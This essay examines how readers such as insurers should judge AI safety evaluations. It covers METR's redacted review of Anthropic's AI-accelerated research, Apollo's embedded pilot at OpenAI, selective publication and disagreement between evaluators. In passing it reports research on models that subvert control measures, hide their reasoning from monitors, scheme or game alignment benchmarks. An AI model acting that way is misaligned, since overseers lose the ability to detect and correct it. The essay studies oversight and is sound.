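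Readers can argue about the 1.9 figure because METR published it along with the alternatives. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't argue about it in the same way. METR opens its assessment by explaining that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

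Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine that evidence, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

### Private evidence and public conclusions

Buck Shlegeris calls this practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and expects to find a better term. His test is whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. The figure of 1.9 doesn't count as laundering, because the reader is trusting METR to copy a number honestly. But to accept that there are no obvious bottlenecks, she has to trust METR's judgement about facts she has never seen.

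Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, draws nearly the same line in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie outright. But she thinks they should be able to read a report and form their own view, without having to trust evaluators' judgement calls on hard scientific questions.

The secrets may belong to the AI company or to the evaluator. METR protected Anthropic's secrets when it reviewed the company's report on sabotage. Shlegeris thinks that when METR or the UK AI Security Institute tests for dangerous capabilities, they mostly protect their own secrets, such as the contents of the tests. He lists Apollo's early scheming evaluations as protecting neither side's secrets.

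Brinsa describes a public statement that was true but gave a poor idea of the private evidence. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

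Nobody had written anything false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But an insurer who read only the public version could easily have assumed the figure was something like 1.3. She learned otherwise because someone outside the company had read both versions and could publish the comparison. This is a good reason to let evaluators see private evidence even when they can't pass most of it on.

Outside reviewers don't always check whether a developer was right to withhold evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff used its models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, but readers who saw that METR had reviewed the report might well have assumed that it did.

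### Can a reader inherit evidence she cannot see?

Some philosophers think a hearer can benefit from evidence she will never see. David Owens compares testimony with memory. Suppose you once worked out that the coast road is quicker and have since forgotten your reasoning. Your belief is still as well supported as that reasoning made it. On Owens's view, a belief you take from someone else inherits that person's justification in much the same way.

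Tyler Burge makes a related distinction between a hearer's own justification, which may consist only of her entitlement to accept what she is told, and the larger body of justification that her knowledge depends on if she gains any. The larger body includes whatever justification the speaker had, and she needn't be able to reproduce any of it.

If this is right, redaction need not matter much. If an insurer is entitled to take METR's word, the evidence in the missing pages supports her belief too, provided that it is good evidence. But it can't justify more confidence in her than it did in METR. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one, so an insurer who remembers only "twice as fast" is more confident than METR was.

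Jennifer Lackey objects that we learn from what speakers say, which need not involve their beliefs. Fred was justified in believing in the badger, but Persia, who told him about it, was not, so he can't have inherited his justification from her. On Lackey's view, a listener's justification depends on whether the statement itself is reliable.

Her view also explains how a well-informed speaker can fail to inform an audience. Suppose an evaluator's staff have overwhelming evidence that a model is safe, but their contract lets the developer write the last sentence of the report. The developer writes "the model is safe", and would have written it whatever the staff found. The sentence is true and the staff know it, but a reader learns nothing from it.

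Lackey's position seems stronger for attestations. A contract, a review by the developer and a round of edits often come between what an evaluator's staff believe and what the public reads, so readers need some idea of what these can change. METR helped by stating that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and that Anthropic's redactions affected the evidence for them.

The inheritance view also gives a reader no way to choose between reports. If two reports have the same conclusion and the same number of redacted pages, the insurer can't tell which one's redactions cover good evidence. She still needs her own reasons to think there is something worth inheriting.

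### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers and evaluators often have legitimate reasons for secrecy. If a model helps a tester plan the release of a pathogen, the report should leave out the plan. If an evaluator publishes its test questions, developers may train later models on them, perhaps by accident, and a high score will then show only that a model remembers the answers. Companies also have trade secrets. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive.

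In METR's case, Anthropic said it redacted information that could accelerate other AI developers. Given the subject of the report, this is partly a safety reason too, since publishing a method for faster AI research would help every competitor speed up. But a redaction can just as easily hide a test that didn't work or a safeguard that somebody forgot to switch on, and outside readers can't tell the difference.

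A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason to withhold material from the public is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence.

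Readers can use Byrne's argument to test any redaction by checking whether it withholds more than the stated reason requires. If it does, it's fair to wonder whether there is another reason. Anthropic's stated reason is about competitors, and a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI systems. Anthropic could correctly answer that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but then it ought to say how likely and why METR's staff were a smaller risk.

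How much a redaction counts against a finding of safety depends on how much more likely the developer is to redact when the model is dangerous. In the base case, a clean report leaves a 7.3% chance of danger. If the developer always redacts details of its training, the insurer learns nothing about the model from the redaction, and her estimate stays at 7.3%. If it redacts heavily for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, heavy redaction multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 and raises her estimate to 10.6%, which makes it a defeater, though a fairly weak one.

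In the first case, nothing the insurer knows undermines the evaluator's conclusion, but she has less support for it than she would like. If the redacted pages describe the tests, she has to guess the detection rate from the evaluator's general competence, so her estimate should probably stay closer to the 20% she started with.

Some assessors assume the worst about whatever a developer keeps secret. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Such a rule gives developers a reason to disclose more, but the scores no longer represent anyone's best guess about the risk. A regulator or a very large insurer might accept that trade-off, but an ordinary reader gains nothing by it, because no developer will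 publish more to improve her opinion.

### What Apollo may publish about OpenAI

The rules on what evaluators can disclose have changed a good deal in a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It included extracts from OpenAI's contracts with evaluators. One extract treated an evaluator's own findings about an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Another made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator would have needed permission even to tell readers about the restrictions.

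In November 2026 Apollo Research agreed to a more open arrangement, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert the methods that keep them under control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo insisted on being able to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency".

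*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far they prevent readers from assessing those conclusions.

The ban on redacting unfavourable findings is weaker than it sounds, because almost any unfavourable fact about an unreleased model is also confidential, so OpenAI will nearly always have a permissible reason to redact it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is more useful to readers. If OpenAI removes the main evidence for one of Apollo's four answers and Apollo says so, readers can give that answer less weight and still rely on the other three.

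Under another term, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides "formal attestation", meaning the company's official confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This creates a chain of testimony. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system worked throughout a training run, OpenAI confirms it, and Apollo includes it in a report. An insurer who reads the report is relying on Apollo to report the confirmation accurately, on whoever signed it at OpenAI, and on what that person knew, which may have been only what the same engineer said. Apollo's name is on the report, but Apollo did little to establish this fact.

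The confirmation adds something because a formal statement commits the company, not just the engineer who made the remark in a meeting, and the company could face serious consequences if the statement turned out to be false. On the assurance view, OpenAI has given its own word. But the company decides which of its employees' remarks become evidence, and it is more likely to confirm the comforting ones.

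Apollo's right to report a refusal partly corrects for this. In an invented example, one in five of the facts Apollo hears about is bad for OpenAI, and OpenAI declines to confirm 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the others. A fact that it declines to confirm then has a 60% chance of being bad. If Apollo couldn't mention refusals, readers wouldn't learn of this one. But if OpenAI's lawyers are cautious and also decline to confirm half of the harmless facts, a refusal raises the chance that a fact is bad only from 20% to 23%. Apollo could help readers by reporting how many confirmations it asked for and how many it received.

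Transluce has accepted a stricter rule in one respect. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about any such model. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because the rule applies whatever Transluce finds, its silence about those models will not be evidence of either danger or safety.

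Apollo's right to discuss its limits has already been somewhat useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers from Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An insurer therefore has reason to be cautious about Apollo's conclusions months before she can read them.

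### What staff will tell an evaluator

Interviews are useful to an evaluator only if people are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

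The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, they said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider can't tell which account is right, because the evidence from OpenAI's investigation is private too. The dismissals affect what staff are likely to tell evaluators, though they don't show that any OpenAI model is dangerous. If the researchers are right, staff have learned that they can be fired for speaking frankly with an evaluator. Even if OpenAI is right, an engineer who isn't sure what they're allowed to share may say less to be safe.

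Suppose an evaluator's tests catch 60% of dangerous models and staff would alert it to a quarter of the rest, for a total of 70%, as in the base case. If staff stop talking to the evaluator, the detection rate falls to 60%, and the chance that a model is dangerous despite a clean report rises from 7.3% to 9.5%. An investigation that relied mostly on interviews would lose much more. Apollo's rule about formal confirmation might help a little, since an engineer may speak more freely knowing that Apollo can't publish the remark on its own.

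### Reports that never appear

A developer can hide an entire evaluation as well as parts of one. The worst case for a reader is that the developer commissions several evaluations and publishes only the one it likes.

Suppose a developer commissions five independent evaluations of the same model, each with the detection and false-alarm rates of the base case, and publishes a single clean report if it gets one. A safe model is practically certain to get at least one clean report. A dangerous model has a 70% chance of being caught each time, but only a 17% chance of being caught all five times (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168), so 83% of dangerous models also get at least one. Of 1,000 models, 166 dangerous ones and 800 safe ones get a published clean report, so about 17% of the models with one are dangerous.

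| Evaluations commissioned, with one clean report published | Chance of danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 14.1% |
| 5 | 17.2% |
| 10 | 19.5% |

When a developer has several evaluations of a model and publishes only one, the evaluator whose report appears has done nothing wrong and may not know that the others exist. Its report would read the same if it were the only one. Selective publication is much worse for readers than the veto that METR disclosed in its earlier work for Anthropic, because a developer that blocks the only evaluation of a model has nothing to publish in its place, but a developer with five can nearly always publish another.

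The insurer can protect herself by finding out how many evaluations took place, since the same page could have been published in each of the following cases. If she thinks one evaluation and five are equally likely, she should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 12.7%. If she learns that there were five and the other four raised alarms, she should be almost certain that it is dangerous. If all five were clean, the chance falls below 0.1%, provided the evaluators don't share the same blind spots.

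Medical researchers register trials before starting them, so others can tell if the results go unpublished. Announcing an AI evaluation in advance has a similar effect. Apollo has said it will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, so people will notice if one doesn't appear.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows why evaluators sometimes agree to disclose less. METR offered participating companies a "silent exit option", which, judging by the name, let them withdraw without public notice. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design. It also says the final text omits some interesting supporting details without marking the omissions. Because the report covered several companies together and avoided singling them out, a company that left over bad results would have made the industry look better than it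 was. The offer may still have been worth making if fewer companies would have joined without it, and METR did tell readers about it.

### Doubts about openness

Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists have different incentives from the companies' staff, and can't contribute much without the evidence. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, since nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether the investigation was any good. She admits that perfect openness isn't possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but didn't include the instructions METR gave to its own AI tools.

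The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that openness does much for trust. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that publishing large amounts of information can fail to reduce deception. People may also write less honestly when they know that everything they write will become public. An evaluator's analyst who would tell colleagues that a result "looks terrible to me" might write that it "warrants further investigation" if the public will read it.

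O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception fits the events at Anthropic rather well. METR kept most of its best evidence secret but deceived nobody, because it said what it was doing. Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was true but gave readers the wrong idea.

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that experts often have reasons only other experts can follow. If they must justify themselves to the public, they may invent simpler reasons, which is a kind of deception. Or they may act only on reasons the public can understand, which Nguyen thinks is worse, because they then stop using some of their expertise. He thinks transparency always has this drawback, but it also catches corruption and bias, and he doesn't want to abolish it.

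An experienced tester may sense that something is wrong in a model's transcripts long before she can put a number on it. If her employer publishes only what it can defend to newspapers, she could easily stop looking for things she can't count. METR's assessment already has a public argument, which centres on the benchmark index, and a private one that its staff found more informative. Anthropic's redactions caused that gap, and METR was candid about it, so readers at least know that the published argument is incomplete.

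Cotra partly answers Nguyen. The readers she has in mind are mostly scientists who can follow difficult reasoning, so an evaluator can publish for them without simplifying it. The layperson still depends on experts, but now relies on many of them, instead of one, to object if the reasoning is bad.

Openness can also discourage people from looking for problems. According to *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledges that a developer required to publish every risk it finds has a reason not to look for any. METR suggests tiered disclosure, with some information going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. That would discourage developers less, though a company might fear a regulator's opinion more than the public's.

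On balance, the case for openness is stronger for what happened in a test than for an expert's overall judgement, because facts about a test are easy to state and hard to embellish. But even for an overall judgement, an evaluator can say how sure its staff were, whether they agreed, and which evidence influenced them most, without claiming that an outsider could repeat the judgement.

### Checking without seeing

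Cryptography can sometimes let people verify a claim without seeing the information behind it. The simplest method is a commitment. METR could run its unredacted report through a standard formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody could reconstruct the report from the string, but if Anthropic released the full text in 2030, anyone could run it through the same formula and confirm that nobody had altered it. This would help a reader decide what to believe today only because people are more careful with a document they can't quietly change.

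A zero-knowledge proof, which computer scientists invented in the 1980s, convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could prove that a particular model gave certain answers to a test while keeping the model's internal parameters secret. That would settle whether the evaluator had tested the version on sale, which SecureBio's readers currently have to rely on OpenAI to tell them. Producing such a proof takes much more computing power than running the model.

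Protected hardware is a cheaper alternative when both sides have secrets. The developer loads its model into a sealed part of a computer chip, and the evaluator loads its secret questions. Neither can read what the other loaded, and the chip releases only the score and a signed record of which software ran. Readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into this kind of hardware before.

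All three methods work best on facts that a computer can check. None could show that fifteen interviews and a set of internal forecasts support the claim that AI caused 80% of an acceleration. For judgements like that, a second person has to read the evidence, though not all of it. If METR had described 50 redacted passages and 10 of the descriptions were misleading, someone who compared eight randomly chosen descriptions with the original passages would have an 86% chance of finding at least one misleading description.

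## What should be believed when evaluators disagree?

Two people can read the same evidence and reach different conclusions. The insurer then has two conflicting reports and usually can't repeat the work behind either one. Before deciding whom to believe, she has to find out what they disagree about, because experts can disagree strongly about a safety report and still agree that the system is safe. Two of METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how different such disagreements can be.

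### The conclusion, the argument and the threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. In May METR agreed with this conclusion, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. METR agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

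Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains what was wrong with the survey. Its most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%, so the answer could not show that the chance was very low.

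Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than the reassuring one, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR noted that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results toward lower risk, though it had no reason to think there had been strong pressure. One of the five never directly gave the reassuring answer, yet Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review that dropped this complaint but kept its objections to the survey itself.

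METR gave Anthropic's main claims separate grades for the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agreed. It agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. But it was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low, since AI could speed up research enormously while people still directed the research.

The November review involved a different kind of disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models can cross it while the risk is still low.

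The threshold seems to be the one in Anthropic's July safety policy, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than, say, more computing power. Anthropic's private estimate and METR's figure of 1.97 both fell just short of 2. People who accept nearly the same number can still disagree about whether it is close enough to 2 to justify a warning.

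The second condition is also ambiguous. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed for October, then AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, and it is unclear from the wording Cotra gives whether that counts.

Both reviews could be described as METR disputing Anthropic's risk report, but they should affect the insurer differently. In May, METR gave her reason to doubt that Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion, along with separate reasons to accept that conclusion, so she should now rely on METR's tests instead of the survey. The November finding about the threshold gives her little reason to think the July models were dangerous, but it does give her a reason to examine their successors more closely.

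### When equals disagree

Most philosophical work on disagreement concerns *epistemic peers*. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, defines them as people in an equally good position to judge a question, and so equally likely to be right about it. David Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends, equally good at arithmetic, each work out in their heads each person's share of the bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think both should become much less confident in their answers until they have checked.

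Christensen and Adam Elga defend *conciliationism*, the view that peers who disagree should move their opinions substantially towards each other. In the simplest version, they give both opinions equal weight. Elga argued that the alternative leads to absurdity. If I could favour my own opinion whenever a peer and I disagreed, after enough disagreements I could conclude that I was the better judge without ever checking which of us was right.

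Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose you and I study the same evidence. You correctly conclude that a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, while I misread the evidence and say 80%. Equal weight requires us both to move to 50%, which gives my misreading as much weight as your correct reading. The view also makes it too easy to be reasonable. If the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misjudge it and say 70% and 90%, they count as reasonable once they both move to 80%.

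Kelly's own *total evidence view* is that people who disagree should consider both the original evidence and what their peers made of it. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it separately to several respected colleagues, who all call it unsound. She should become less certain, even though she is right, because she could have made a mistake without noticing. But she still has the proof, which is extremely strong evidence, and one colleague's error shouldn't cancel it.

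*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* takes the conciliationist side against Kelly, arguing that something close to equal weight must be correct. One difficulty with Kelly's view is that the person who misread the evidence also thinks she read it properly, so telling both people to follow the evidence may leave both with their original beliefs. Kelly replies that people have some, though imperfect, ability to tell when they are reasoning well.

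### The position of an onlooker

The insurer mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Kelly and the conciliationists agree about someone in her position. If all she knows is what a group of peers believe, Kelly says, she should give their opinions equal weight. He compares opinions to thermometer readings. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, owning one gives me no reason to prefer its reading. Neither evaluator's reasoning is the insurer's own, so she has even less temptation to favour one.

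An onlooker can therefore reasonably reject a view that a disputant reasonably keeps. Someone who hears only that one mathematician accepts a proof and four equally good ones reject it should side with the four, even though the four are wrong in Kelly's example.

Readers of attestations can usually judge some of the evidence themselves, though. The insurer doesn't need training in machine learning to see that "below 50%" doesn't establish "very low". On that point, Kelly's view allows her to use the evidence directly instead of merely noting that METR and Anthropic disagree.

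The people who disagree are often not peers either. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation and didn't see the unredacted report, so Anthropic's staff had far more evidence than she did. They also had an interest in the answer. Giving the two views equal weight would be arbitrary, and the insurer would do better to ask what Cotra's judgment is based on. Her judgment is based mainly on METR's published findings about progress up to October, so it doesn't contradict METR's more cautious finding about the July models.

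### One clean report and one alarm

Unlike the friends at the restaurant, who looked at the same bill, two evaluators who each run their own tests have different evidence. A reader should combine that evidence instead of averaging their opinions. Suppose two evaluators, each as accurate as the one in the base case, test the same 1,000 models for the same danger and make mistakes independently.

| What the two evaluators report | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
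|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 18 | 722 | 2.4% |
| One clean, one alarm | 84 | 76 | 52.5% |
| Both alarms | 98 | 2 | 98% |

In the middle row, where the reports conflict, the insurer should be much more worried than she was before reading either one. The reports don't cancel out and return her to the 20% she started with, because the alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 14 and the clean report divides them by only about 3.

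Averaging the two estimates would also mislead her. She would say 7.3% after the clean report alone and 78% after the alarm alone, which average to about 43%. An average can never be more extreme than the estimates in it, so after two clean reports she would stay at 7.3%, when two independent ones justify 2.4%.

Following the majority is no better. If two evaluators report that a model is safe and one raises an alarm, the chance that it is dangerous is 26%, which is higher than before anyone tested it. A third clean report lowers the chance to about 10%.

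These figures are for an insurer who knows nothing about why the evaluators disagree. If the alarm came with a transcript, the other evaluator could run the same scenario. If the behaviour appears again, that evaluator's clean report matters little, because it hadn't tried the right test. If the behaviour doesn't appear in hundreds of attempts on the same version, the alarm was probably a fluke or an error in the setup. The insurer will usually learn more from having the disputed test repeated than from asking a third evaluator for a general opinion.

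### Do numbers count?

In his 2001 paper on experts, Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A novice who knows the guru's view gains no further evidence for it by learning that a thousand followers share it. Each would have agreed with the guru whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule.

If a second evaluator, or even a tenth, merely repeats the first one's clean report, the insurer's estimate of the chance of danger stays at 7.3%. If the second evaluator copies half the time and otherwise runs its own tests, two clean reports lower the estimate to 5%, a smaller drop than if it always ran its own tests.

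Copying makes agreement between evaluators weaker evidence, but it doesn't change what to conclude when they disagree. A copied report always matches the original, so if the reports differ, the second evaluator must have done its own work this time. A clean report from one and an alarm from the other therefore still leave a 52.5% chance of danger, however often the second evaluator copies.

David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote *Testimony*) replied that Goldman had dismissed dependent opinions too quickly. An expert who adopts somebody else's view has usually chosen whom to follow, and may be good at choosing. Lackey similarly argues that an expert can rely on a colleague while still judging the colleague's reliability, watching for mistakes and taking responsibility for the resulting belief. She calls this autonomous dependence, and thinks the blind follower in Goldman's example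 is hardly an expert at all.

Suppose, in the base case, there is an even chance that the first evaluator's test is sound, with the usual 70% detection rate, or so faulty that it flags dangerous and safe models equally often, 5% of the time. A clean report then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to only 14.1%. Suppose a second evaluator then reviews the first one's methods, without testing the model, and endorses them. If the second evaluator would endorse 90% of sound tests but only 40% of faulty ones, that probability falls further, to 11.6%.

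Coady and Lackey are right that the second opinion is worth something here, but Goldman's formula already allows for it. A reviewer who rejects many faulty tests is more likely to endorse the first evaluator when that evaluator is right than when it is wrong, which is all Goldman requires for a second opinion to count. The insurer needs to find out whether the second evaluator would have noticed a mistake and said so.

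### What evaluators share

Evaluators may not be independent even if none of them copies another, most simply when they all get their information from the developer. In October Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic is a useful check on its reasoning. But if Anthropic's report left out an incident, neither conclusion would reflect it, so a reader shouldn't treat them as two separate investigations.

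Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude might well catch a gap in the argument, but it is far from independent, because Anthropic trained it and a fault in that training could affect both the models under review and the review.

Evaluators may also use the same methods. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. If it did, every evaluator using similar tests would get the same misleading result, even if the evaluators were honest and shared no staff.

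Staff who trained in the same places may overlook the same possibilities, and evaluators with the same funders may have the same reasons to soften a finding. These influences are harder to detect than a shared data set, and readers can't tell from a list of ten evaluators whether they are present.

A blind spot shared by all evaluators limits how much further reports can help. Suppose no existing test can detect 15% of dangerous models, and each evaluator independently catches about 82% of the rest, which again gives a detection rate of 70%. Two clean reports then leave a 4.7% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 2.4%. A third lowers it to 4.3%, and no number of further clean reports would lower it more. At that point the insurer should want a different kind of test rather than another evaluator.

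Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who expected to disagree. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially, and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected it to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. When METR then reported that the pace of progress had about doubled, readers had some reason to think it wasn't repeating what it already believed. But METR still depended on Anthropic's data, so its conclusion could be wrong for other reasons.

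### Agreeing on the risk but not on what is safe enough

Suppose two evaluators both conclude that a model has a 7.3% chance of being dangerous. The first accepts any chance below 10% and the second accepts only a chance below 5%, so the first publishes "acceptable" and the second "unacceptable". An insurer who sees only those two words might treat them as a clean report and an alarm, and estimate the chance of danger at 52.5%, about seven times what both evaluators believe.

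She can often avoid this mistake by asking whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted the same estimate. METR and Anthropic would have stopped arguing about the survey if they had agreed on how likely Opus 4.6 was to replace a researcher. The two evaluators with different limits already agree on the probability, so further testing will not reconcile them.

Real disputes often mix questions of fact with questions of judgment. Whether progress has doubled is a question of fact, but someone had to decide that a warning should come at doubling rather than at a 50% increase. Like any threshold, this one involves a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, and a better measurement of progress can't settle where it should be set.

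Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous risk report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update. But if one model was below the threshold in February and another was below it in August, a reader can't conclude that their capabilities were similar, because the threshold changed in between.

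### Should a reader defer to an evaluator's values?

If "safe enough" is partly a value judgment, it is unclear whether a reader should accept it on someone's word. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend's word can clearly justify believing that a taco truck is open, but it is much less clear that her word alone can justify believing that eating the truck's carne asada is morally wrong.

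Alison Hills argues that even if a friend could give you moral knowledge, you should also want to understand why an act is wrong, and a bare verdict doesn't give you that understanding. Sarah McGrath raises the problem that we can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have no independent way to check how often a supposed moral expert is right, which would be an even worse problem for a reductionist.

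Others think relying on moral testimony can be respectable. Karen Jones describes a man who knows he is bad at noticing sexism and relies on the judgment of the women he lives with. He seems wiser than someone who insists on seeing it for himself. People also often ask friends for moral advice, especially when they suspect their own interests are distorting their view.

Jones's example supports listening to evaluators about how bad a harm would be. A tester who has watched a model break into a company's network may appreciate how much damage it could do, while an insurer who has only read about the break-in may underestimate the damage. But knowing what the harm would be like gives the tester no special authority over how much of it other people should risk for cheaper software.

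The insurer should therefore defer to the evaluator a good deal on how likely a danger is, somewhat less on how bad it would be, and very little on whether the risk is worth taking. If the evaluator publishes its estimate as well as its verdict, she can compare the 7.3% with her own limit. An ordinary user with little at stake might reasonably adopt an evaluator's limit to save time, as long as the evaluator set it with users like him in mind. This is harder to justify for a legislator, because she is deciding for other people.

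### When disagreement is reassuring

If evaluators never disagreed with a developer or with one another, readers would have to wonder whether the evaluators were free to disagree. Suppose the insurer thinks an evaluator is equally likely to report its results faithfully or to clear every model whatever it finds. In the base case, a faithful evaluator clears 82% of models, so it would clear five in a row only 37% of the time. After clean reports on five different models, the chance that the evaluator is faithful falls from 50% to 27%. A clean report on a sixth model would then lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 17%.

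If one of those five reports had been an alarm, she would know that the evaluator doesn't clear every model. On these assumptions, the evaluator would then have to be faithful, and the same clean report on the sixth model would lower her estimate of the danger to 7.3%.

Disagreement inside an evaluator can be informative in the same way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* notes that METR's team was not unanimous in judging that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and that METR disclosed this. Cotra went further in public than METR, her employer, had, and she still works there. Both facts make it less likely that METR's staff have to say the same thing, though neither shows that METR is right about Anthropic.

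Small criticisms, such as METR's complaint about the miscounted survey answer, are only weak evidence that an evaluator would be free to call a finished model too dangerous to release. Evaluators could also disagree because poor tests make their results mostly noise. If two evaluators keep contradicting each other about the same version of a model, and neither can reproduce the other's results, a reader should trust both less.

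Even healthy disagreement between evaluators is reassuring only about the evaluators, not about the model's safety. An insurer might think better of an evaluator for raising an alarm about a model that another evaluator had cleared, but still refuse to insure anyone who uses that model.

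## Can institutions do the checking that individuals cannot?

Someone who collects a prescription can rely on the pharmacist without testing the tablets or asking about his training, because an exam board has examined him, inspectors visit his shop, and a regulator can take away his licence. The insurer has far fewer safeguards when she reads about an AI system, and she can't repeat Apollo's tests, watch METR's staff argue over a sentence or read what Anthropic redacted. If somebody else selected evaluators, monitored them and punished the bad ones, she might reasonably rely on that oversight instead of checking for herself.

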